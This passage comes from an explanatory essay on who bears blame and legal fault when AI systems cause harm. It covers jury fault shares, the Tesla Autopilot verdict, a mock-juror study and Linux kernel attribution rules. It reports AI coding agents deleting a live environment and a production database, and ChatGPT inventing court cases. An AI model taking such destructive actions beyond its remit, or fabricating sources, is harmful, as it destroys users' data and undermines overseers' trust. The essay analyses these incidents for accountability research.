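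How much blame the engineer deserves depends on facts that neither side has published. Since Kiro asks for authorisation by default, the engineer must either have approved the deletion or been using a setting that let Kiro act without asking. The senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the latter. The engineer would have little excuse if they approved a clear request to delete a live environment, but a good one if they followed the team's usual practice and the permissions were wider than anyone expected.

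Amazon also had a commercial reason to blame the user. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agentic tools, so stories about outages caused by AI are particularly unwelcome. This motive is a reason to read its statement carefully, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error affect more than it should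 have. So even by Amazon's account, the engineer was not the only source of the trouble, since others had left the wiki out of date and built systems that did not contain the error.

Nolan's main example shows when an operator can fairly take the blame. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes. He had set up the work and removed the safety checks himself, and no manager was hurrying him.

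### Why requiring human oversight can make things worse

Amazon responded to the outage by adding a human check, and governments favour the same remedy. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state legislation.

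Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make accountability worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't. An agency can therefore adopt a doubtful algorithm and reassure the public that its frontline staff will catch the errors. When the staff miss one, the agency's leaders can blame them instead of being held accountable for the decision to use the algorithm.

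In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. That criticism was fair, because the detectives should have looked for other evidence, but it did not explain why the department relied on software that needed such careful checking.

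More recent evidence also suggests that people are poor at catching AI errors. Ren's students often accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers, and the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green made the same point about the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts, given their many cases and tight schedule. None of these sources measures how many more errors reviewers miss as they speed up, which a company would need to know to set a fair workload.

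The workload could become much heavier. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) profiles the Kiro team, whose work is moving towards planning and design decisions. If each of 50 agents asked one engineer for approval every ten minutes, the engineer would have 12 seconds per request and no time for anything else. More reliable agents might not help, since the NTSB's point about complacency implies that reviewers become less watchful as errors become rarer.

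Teams can protect a reviewer's attention by asking for it less often. Kiro's developers use an agent to investigate alarms from their own service, and *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the actions the agent takes with its tools only read data. People can therefore reserve their approval for the other 3.1%, which might change something. When one alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent wrote a diagnosis with evidence and a recommendation for the engineer on call within 14 minutes. The engineer had the authority to decide and a manageable amount to read. But the information came from the agent, and a tired engineer might not notice if it had left out the most important fact.

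Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it, and the public could review and reject the plan. The retailer could run a similar check on a small scale by occasionally sending its reviewers harmless test requests to delete the wrong records and counting how many they refused. If the reviewers approved most of them, the managers would know that the approval step offered little protection, and could hardly blame the reviewers for the next real mistake.

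### Lawyers who file invented cases

Blaming the nearest human is easier to defend when a lawyer files citations that an AI has invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT made up several court decisions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking it. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the cases, but the two men kept defending them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Courts have since sanctioned many other lawyers for the same mistake.

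Schwartz and LoDuca could have prevented the harm. Looking up the cases, a basic legal skill, would have shown that they did not exist. They had time to do this before filing, and more time after the airline's lawyers raised doubts. LoDuca could also have refused to sign. Schwartz said he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, which was a more plausible excuse in early 2023 than it would be now. But he did not need to understand ChatGPT to look the cases up elsewhere instead of asking ChatGPT whether they were real.

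A lawyer can check a citation against an independent source before anything irreversible happens. A safety driver has only seconds to react, and someone approving an agent's action may have only the agent's description of it. But a lawyer's firm can still share the blame. Schwartz's firm subscribed to a research service with limited access to federal cases, and the judge made the firm jointly responsible for the fine. A junior lawyer with an impossible deadline and no way to look up cases would have a much better excuse than Schwartz, and the supervisor who set the deadline would deserve more of the blame.

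### Excuses for operators and for executives

People could use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse carelessness, since almost any employee can point to pressure from above or a badly designed screen. LAist quotes the prosecutor's answer to this in the Uber case: "The defendant had one job and one job only". Operators would also have less reason to pay attention if they expected to escape blame whenever a larger system was involved.

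Elish's definition partly answers this objection, because it covers only people who had limited control. Vasquez could have watched the road, and Schwartz could have looked up the cases. It is harder to decide how much of the blame each party should bear. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because, with only one employee in the car, a crash had been a matter of time. The lawyer did not ask the judge to excuse her. A criminal court has no good way to act on that argument when the company is not on trial. A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, as one later did in a case against Tesla.

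Blaming the machine can protect people at the top. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that institutions may say "the algorithm made the decision" to hide the choices of those who designed and deployed it. They discuss a 2023 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

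UnitedHealth, like Amazon, points to people rather than the machine in its defence. Whether a company blames people or the AI probably depends on its interests. A company that sells an AI system has reason to blame the user, while one that bought the system may prefer to blame the AI. Either explanation can leave out the executives who chose to use the system and decided how much checking to pay for.

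### What people's blame can reveal

Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame it. They treat the blame as a sign of where something went wrong, and distinguish three kinds of complaint. People who say they don't know how the system works are pointing to a failure to make it understandable. Those who say they could not change its decision are pointing to an organisation that gave it too much authority. Those who say it should never have been able to do what it did believe that its design, training or use has broken a basic moral or safety standard.

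The retailer could learn from each of these. It would have reason to redesign the request if reviewers said they could not tell what the agent was about to delete, and to change their targets if they said they could not refuse requests without missing them. Customers might ask why an agent could delete their records at all, and the platform team would have to answer.

This is a reasonable way to start an investigation, but *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* is an opinion article, and its categories still need testing against what investigators eventually find. Public blame also depends on which parts of the story people hear. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less once the story mentioned the developer, and newspaper readers in 1979 heard mostly about the operators' mistakes. Complaints from people who have worked with a system are probably more useful than the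 reactions of people who have read about it. For example, an operator at Three Mile Island could have complained before the accident that the control room did not show the water level, which was a real defect.

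## How do courts divide fault, and who receives the machine's share?

When an American civil jury divides the blame for an accident, it usually assigns each party a percentage of the legal fault, called a fault share. The judge then uses the state's rules to turn the percentages into money. These rules differ so much that, with the same percentages, a victim can recover most of their losses in one state and nothing in another.

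### A $100,000 loss under different rules

Suppose the records the retailer's agent deleted included the orders of a caterer who sold through the retailer's website, and the caterer lost $100,000 in business. This time, the engineer who instructed the agent is a freelancer. A jury finds the retailer 55% at fault for the broad permissions and hasty approvals, the engineer 35% at fault for a vague instruction, and the caterer 10% at fault for ignoring a reminder to keep copies.

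Under comparative fault, a court first reduces the caterer's damages by the caterer's own percentage of fault, so the caterer can recover up to $90,000. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. Many others deny recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches a cutoff of about half. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), for example, bar people from recovering damages if they were more than 50% at fault for their own harm, except in medical negligence cases.

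The court then needs a rule for who owes the $90,000. Under several liability, each party pays only its own fault share, so the retailer owes $55,000 and the engineer $35,000. If the engineer has no money, the caterer goes without that $35,000. Under joint and several liability, the caterer may collect the whole $90,000 from the retailer, which can then try to recover $35,000 from the engineer. This puts the risk that one wrongdoer can't pay on the other wrongdoer rather than the victim. If everyone can pay, the two rules have the same result.

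Joint and several liability can be harsh on a rich defendant who is only slightly at fault. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Some states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share of fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. In those states, the retailer would be liable for the full $90,000 because it was 55% at fault. If the jury had found it 45% at fault, it would owe only $45,000.

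The result changes again if the engineer is the retailer's employee. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The retailer would owe the engineer's $35,000 as well as its own $55,000, whether or not the state had joint and several liability.

| Rule | Most the retailer can owe | Most the engineer can owe | What the caterer can collect if the engineer has no money |
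|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $55,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Several liability, with the engineer as an employee | $90,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Vicarious liability can also push an employer over the threshold for joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. A company that shifts blame to its own staff may therefore help its reputation without saving any money.

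### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

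Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, as Tesla (2026) reported to its investors. The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Florida's statute applies several liability to both negligence and product cases, so Tesla owes 33% of the $129 million, or about $43 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this goes to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Tesla alone owes the punitive damages, which bring its total to about $243 million. It therefore owes far more than the value of McGee's share, although it had half as much of the fault.

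McGee's 67% share of the fault comes to about $86 million, but he was not a defendant. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Florida lets a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the case, if the defendant can prove that person's fault. Each percentage point assigned to that person reduces what the defendant owes. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for much of the $86 million too.

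The jury assigned no percentage of fault to Autopilot itself. It counted Autopilot's failings against Tesla only so far as it thought Tesla had designed the car badly or given inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also objected to the name "Autopilot", which critics have long called misleading.

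Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused on February 19, 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla filed a notice of appeal on March 16.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support the company. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and get hit from behind. The groups warn that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more.

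This argument has some merit, since a car without driver assistance would probably not have led to the same lawsuit. But it does not answer the complaint that Tesla encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot too much. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says McGee believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash. If so, Autopilot gave him a reason to look for his phone that he would not have had in a car without it. He still chose to look away, so he is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than an operator who could not have prevented the crash.

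The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's $43 million share, the limit would be about $128 million. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which is nearly five times Tesla's share but only about one and a half times the full $129 million in compensatory damages. A company's share of fault could therefore limit its punitive damages as well as the compensation it pays. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

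According to Electrek, Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that certain crash data existed, but an outside researcher managed to recover it. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned the company for violations that were "willful" and "deliberate". A developer or deployer often holds the only complete record of what an AI system did, so victims may depend on their opponent for evidence.

The verdict is less encouraging for operators who are harmed themselves, because Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders with no share of the fault. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing. A business that gave an agent careless permissions and lost its own data could face the same problem if it sued the developer. Under Florida's present rule, it would recover nothing if a jury found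 it 67% at fault.

### What happens when jurors cannot blame the AI

Real jurors never get to assign fault to an AI system, so their verdicts cannot show how many would do so. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues first let mock jurors assign fault to the AI system, then removed that option.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans, each of whom judged two of four stories. One was about a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from TikTok videos. Another was about a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with earlier kidney problems. In the third, an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system that later leaked it. In the last, as in the retailer's case, an AI system deleted business data. The victim managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

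Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the operator and the AI. In these stories, the deployer is the company that offers the AI system, and the operator is the person who uses it. Participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often in stories where the deployer had helped cause the harm. The AI received some fault in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet.

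One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted important files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another gave the AI some fault for leaking the manuscript, but less than they might have, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Blaming the AI can therefore mean excusing the deployer, or it can include some blame meant for the deployer.

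Joo's research linked blaming an AI to believing that it has a human-like mind. But the fault that the mock jurors gave the AI correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with how far they thought the systems they used could plan or feel.

Three participants began with identical answers about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the operator and 15% to the AI. Once the AI was excluded, its 15% had to be reassigned, and the researchers compared participants' second answers with two reference rules.

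Under the absolute rule, the deployer absorbs the AI's whole 15% share, so the deployer's share rises from 40% to 55% and the others stay the same. Under the proportional rule, everyone's share grows at the same rate. The three remaining shares add up to 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%. The deployer's 40% becomes about 47%, the operator's 35% about 41%, and the victim's 10% about 12%.

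| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | Operator | Victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Proportional rule | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third participant's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The first participant's second answer matched the absolute rule, and the second participant's matched the proportional rule. The third participant shifted much more blame, lowering the deployer's share by 10 points although the only party removed was the deployer's own AI. If liability were several and the operator had no money, the victim could collect $55,000 under the absolute rule but only $30,000 under the third participant's figures.

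The researchers call this blame leakage, and its frequency depends on the reference rule. Under the absolute rule, fault leaked to the victim or the operator in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the victim only in 23 of these, to the operator only in 31, and to both in 17. Under the proportional rule, fault leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share, so it counts someone who only scaled up the other three shares in proportion as leaking blame. The 27% figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about who deserved the blame. American courts also tend to scale shares proportionally when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for instance, a California court turned shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80% after excluding an insolvent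 party.

Both figures apply only to people who had blamed the AI in the first place. Leakage beyond proportional scaling occurred in 26 of all 389 usable answers, or about 7%. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed if people had simply judged the same story twice. Participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another. The study shows that blame can leak from an AI to a victim, but it does not justify predicting that this will happen in a quarter of real verdicts.

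### Would a stricter rule distort verdicts?

Joint and several liability would protect victims from one effect of leakage. If the third participant's division of fault became a verdict, the victim could collect $75,000 from the deployer under this rule instead of $30,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* recommends the rule when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. Nevada and Oregon have made similar exceptions: they generally use several liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for some environmental harms, including toxic spills.

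Jurors who feel sorry for a victim might find a rich deployer slightly at fault just so that it has to pay. To test this, the researchers taught about two thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold, where a small change in fault could greatly change what each party owed. An on-screen calculator showed them the amounts. These participants crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned ordinary proportional rules.

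Some of the exceptions look deliberate. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which restored the victim's right to compensation, and gave nearly the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story mentioned no such promise. None of the participants who explained moving a share across a threshold mentioned the money.

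Across the four rules combined, answers favouring the victim became about 4 percentage points more common, though the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to nearly 8 points. None of the rules had a clear effect by itself. These results are fairly reassuring about the proposal, but they come from mock jurors, who never meet an injured plaintiff and might decide differently if they did.

The proposal would not help victims who are assigned the AI's share of the blame, because comparative fault reduces their compensation before joint and several liability applies. Under the third participant's division, the victim still receives $15,000 less than under the absolute rule. The researchers also accept that the rule could burden smaller developers and deployers, since a start-up that was 5% at fault might have to pay for a customer's recklessness. They think the stronger incentive to prevent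 and insure against harm justifies this burden, but their experiment did not test this.

### Treating the AI as an employee or a product

A court could avoid leakage by assigning the AI's share to a company from the start, for example by treating the AI like an employee. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a party that is vicariously liable for another person, as an employer can be for an employee, bears that person's entire share. In the manuscript story, the deployer would bear 55%, the same result as under the absolute rule.

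The policy argument is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. If a person hired to clear the retailer's storage carelessly deleted the caterer's orders, the retailer would have to pay. It seems odd for the caterer to be worse off because an AI agent did the same job.

The analogy to an employer is imperfect, because an employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has done something wrong, and an AI system owes no duty that it could breach. Courts would have to ask whether a careful person in the agent's position would have deleted the records. That test makes sense for managing storage, but less sense for tasks that no person could do. Courts would also have to decide who the employer was, since the retailer gave the agent its task and permissions, while the developer trained it and set its defaults.

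The other approach is to treat the AI as a defective product. Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In 1944, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. An AI developer with millions of customers could do the same, whereas a victim who bore the cost alone could be ruined.

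The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products released from December 9, 2026. The manufacturer, which for an agent would usually be the developer, is liable for defects. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

Unlike Florida's rule, the directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying a victim less because a third party contributed to the harm. If a European court found that a defect in a car had helped cause a crash like McGee's, the manufacturer could owe a bystander full compensation despite the driver's carelessness. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from the driver.

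The directive would do little for the caterer, because it protects individuals rather than businesses and excludes data that people use professionally. It could help someone if an agent destroyed their family photographs, but they would still need to show that the agent was defective, which is not obvious when it has followed a vague instruction badly. No American state has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, although plaintiffs can sue under ordinary product liability law, as they did against Tesla.

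### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more limited. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The retailer could not defend against the caterer's claim by saying that the agent chose the records on its own.

The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that its own conduct did not cause the loss, or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 therefore stops it from blaming the machine but does not decide who should take the machine's share of the fault. Similarly, when the researchers told the mock jurors that the AI could not be at fault, some moved its blame to the victim or the operator. A company that can no longer blame its agent has more reason to blame the person who approved the agent's action.

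Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's AI Act in 2026, covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Under the law, courts divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. If a lender's system unlawfully rejected applicants because of their race, the court would compare the developer's conduct, such as building and testing the system, with the lender's, such as configuring and using it.

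SB 26-189 also voids some indemnity clauses, which are contract terms that make one company cover another's liability. Without this rule, a developer with more bargaining power could accept its share of fault in court and then make the deployer pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* leaves the division between developer and deployer largely to contracts, on the ground that both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That assumption is realistic for two large companies but less so for a small business that clicks to accept standard terms like those Treude examined, which make the customer responsible for the output.

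Dividing fault between two companies should also make it harder to blame the employee who ran the system. But the law would not apply to the retailer's deleted records, because the agent was not deciding whether anyone got a job or a loan.

### What protects an individual employee

An employee's main protection is that the employer can usually pay the claim. If the engineer and the two reviewers work for the retailer, the caterer can claim its full losses from the retailer and has little reason to sue any of the three. Businesses often insure against their employees' mistakes, which makes the caterer even less likely to sue them individually.

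Vicarious liability does not, however, remove the employee's own liability. The caterer could still sue the engineer personally, and might do so if the retailer went bankrupt. The employer may also have a claim against the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver negligently ran over his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the son. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there had been collusion or wilful misconduct.

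California gives employees more security, because its Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct consequence of doing their jobs or obeying instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. German courts limit what an employer can recover from an employee according to how careless the employee was. A slightly negligent employee normally pays nothing, while a grossly negligent one may have to pay most or all of the loss.

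These rules protect employees' money but not their jobs. The retailer could pay the caterer in full and still dismiss both reviewers. An employer's liability also doesn't protect anyone from prosecution or professional discipline. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, but Vasquez still received a criminal sentence, and Schwartz and LoDuca had to answer personally to the court for the invented cases in their filings.

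Freelancers and consumers are less protected because no employer automatically pays for their mistakes. A freelancer who runs an agent for the retailer could owe $35,000 for the same vague instruction that would have cost an employee nothing. The contract might require the retailer to cover such losses, but it might just as easily require the freelancer to cover the retailer's. As companies hire outside contractors to supervise agents, more of the people approving the agents' actions may lack an employee's protection.

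How hard a defendant tries to blame an employee also depends on who the defendant is. If the caterer sues only the retailer, the retailer gains nothing financially by shifting fault to its reviewers, since it has to pay their share. If the caterer sues the developer in a state with several liability, the developer would benefit from every percentage point of fault the jury assigned to the reviewers or the retailer. The reviewers might then have to defend their conduct even though nobody had sued them.

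### Making the AI a legal person

Under all these rules, courts look for a human or a company to take the AI's share. The law could instead leave that share with the AI by making it a legal person, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The European Commission did not propose it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

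Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point out that legal persons need not be human or conscious. A company cannot feel guilt, but courts can fine it and make it pay compensation. In maritime law, a claimant can sometimes sue a ship and have it sold to pay a debt. If an AI system had its own money or insurance, a victim could recover from it without working out which of the people and companies involved had been careless. This would be most useful when the system caused harm even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care, because the victim would otherwise receive nothing.

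Legal personhood for AI would also match how some people already assign fault. The mock jurors who blamed the AI could have left its share of the fault with the AI, and none of that share would have shifted to the victim.

The AI's 15% share is worth nothing unless the AI can pay. In the manuscript story, a victim with a $100,000 loss could collect $40,000 from the deployer and $35,000 from the operator under several liability. Collecting the AI's $15,000 share would depend on how much money someone had given the AI. Developers and deployers would have a strong incentive to give it as little as the law allowed and then argue that it had acted independently, an argument California has just banned.

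A legislature could require the developer or deployer of an AI system to insure it, as countries do with car owners, instead of making the AI a legal person that carries its own insurance. A public compensation fund could cover harm for which nobody was at fault. These options would pay victims in the cases where personhood would be most useful, while leaving companies responsible for their own carelessness.

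Another difficulty is that fining an agent may not change its behaviour, unless its developer has trained it to care about money. Fines deter companies, when they do, because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. The developer would also be the one to correct the agent's fault, so penalising the developer seems more likely to get the agent fixed.

Some people may favour legal personhood for AI systems because they think these systems could have interests that deserve protection, but that would not by itself make personhood a good way to compensate victims. A court that accepted AI personhood would still need to identify which AI to hold liable. Thousands of copies of one model may run at once, each with different instructions and permissions, and a single workflow may pass a task through several models before one of them deletes anything.

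## Can each contributor's part in a failure be traced and calculated?

Jurors can divide fault by percentages without explaining how they chose the numbers. A company investigating its own failure could try to be more exact, because an agentic workflow can keep a record of every step, and several formulas turn people's contributions into shares. But nobody can use the formulas until they have established who did what.

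### What a log needs to hold

A log is a record that software makes while it runs. The retailer could use a log of the agent's commands to see which records the agent deleted and when. But it could not tell from the log whether the reviewers had any way of knowing that the records were live, so it would need more information to judge everyone involved.

| Event | What the log should hold | What the retailer could learn from it |
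|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the goal | The engineer's exact words and any later changes | Whether the engineer asked for this deletion or the agent chose it |
| Someone grants permissions | Who allowed each kind of action, when, and what the default was | Whether the platform team chose the broad permissions or just left the developer's settings alone |
| The agent acts | Each command and its result, and the model and instructions the agent was using | Whether the agent misread the request or worked from wrong information |
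| Someone approves | The request as it appeared on the reviewer's screen, how long it was open, and the decision | Whether the reviewer had the information and time to refuse |

Companies may well lack records of users' checks, since Farrag and Saber found none in the coding agents they examined. Storing the reviewer's name and the time of approval is not enough, because the approval screen may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The log should therefore also keep a copy of what the reviewer saw.

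Viewing time is better evidence of carelessness than of care. Nobody can read a long list of records in four seconds, so a request containing one went unread if it was open for only that long. If it was open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have read it with full attention or may have been doing something else.

Even this log would leave out the speed target, which managers probably set in a meeting or an email. A log mostly covers people who use the system, so an investigator who relies on it alone will find much more evidence about the reviewers than about the managers. Reviewers may also dislike having their employer time them. A record that could clear a reviewer who had no chance to read a request could also help a manager discipline one who was merely slow.

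### Who signs for code in the Linux kernel

Programmers who share code have long tracked who changed what. They save each change as a commit, which records the altered lines, the author, the date and usually a reason. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also attach tags in which named people vouch for specific things about the change.

Contributors who add a "Signed-off-by" tag certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, confirming that they have the right to submit the code. The documentation for Gerrit, a code review tool, quotes the kernel's definitions of two other tags. People who add a "Reviewed-by" tag state that they have carried out a technical review of whether the change is appropriate and ready to include. A "Tested-by" tag means the named person has successfully tested the change in some environment. A kernel reviewer therefore states specifically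 what they did, whereas the retailer's reviewers only clicked a button.

For example, in July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) wrote a patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, that added two lines to the kernel's documentation and removed six. It carries sign-offs from Brauner and Jonathan Corbet and the names of three reviewers. If the change had caused trouble, anyone could have seen which five people to ask, but not how long the reviewers had spent on it.

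Brauner's patch changed the "Assisted-by" tag, which kernel developers had introduced earlier in 2026 to record the use of AI. The Linux kernel documentation at first required the tag to name the AI tool and the model version. Brauner reduced this to "LLM", for large language model, arguing that naming models gave their makers "free advertising" and added little useful information.

By October, another developer, Sasha Levin, was proposing to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits to the next version of the kernel carried the tag, although actual AI use was probably much higher. Many contributors had not heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers, who decide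 what goes into the kernel, chose to drop the requirement.

The tag was poor evidence because an investigator could not tell whether a person had written an untagged commit, just as nobody could tell from the drug trial's empty validation role whether anyone had checked Ben's data.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, and its current rule makes the human who submits code fully responsible for it. The submitter must review all AI-generated code and add their own sign-off. AI agents must not sign off on code, because only humans can legally certify its origin. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must state plainly if it could not build or test its fix, and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

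Contributors should still disclose how they used AI. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which Levin's proposal left in place, suggests listing the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the affected parts of the code, and how the contributor tested the result. Contributors must also understand what they submit and be able to defend it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, agrees, and argued in October that this understanding matters more than which tools a developer used.

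A critic's blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), objects that if terrible defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. It quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how each patch was made, but would prefer this in the cover letter (the message that introduces a set of patches) rather than the changelog (the description that stays with the code). Reviewers would then have the information when they needed it, but someone tracing a bug years later would have to find an old email.

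The critic is right that this change makes tracing harder, though tags on a tenth of commits did not help much. It does less damage to accountability, since the person who signed is responsible for the code regardless of who or what wrote it. The kernel's developers mainly lose a chance to learn which kinds of AI-written code tend to fail.

The retailer could copy the kernel's practice of signing commits, but signatures would not be enough. Its agent deleted data by running a command, which might not appear in a commit record. Kernel developers can also take their time before they sign. If the retailer's reviewers had to "take full responsibility" for something they had a minute to read, the signature would become a moral crumple zone, putting the blame on people who had little control over the failure.

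### Finding the decisive mistake automatically

An agent can produce a log far too long to read comfortably, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means finding which agent or person caused a workflow to fail, and at which step.

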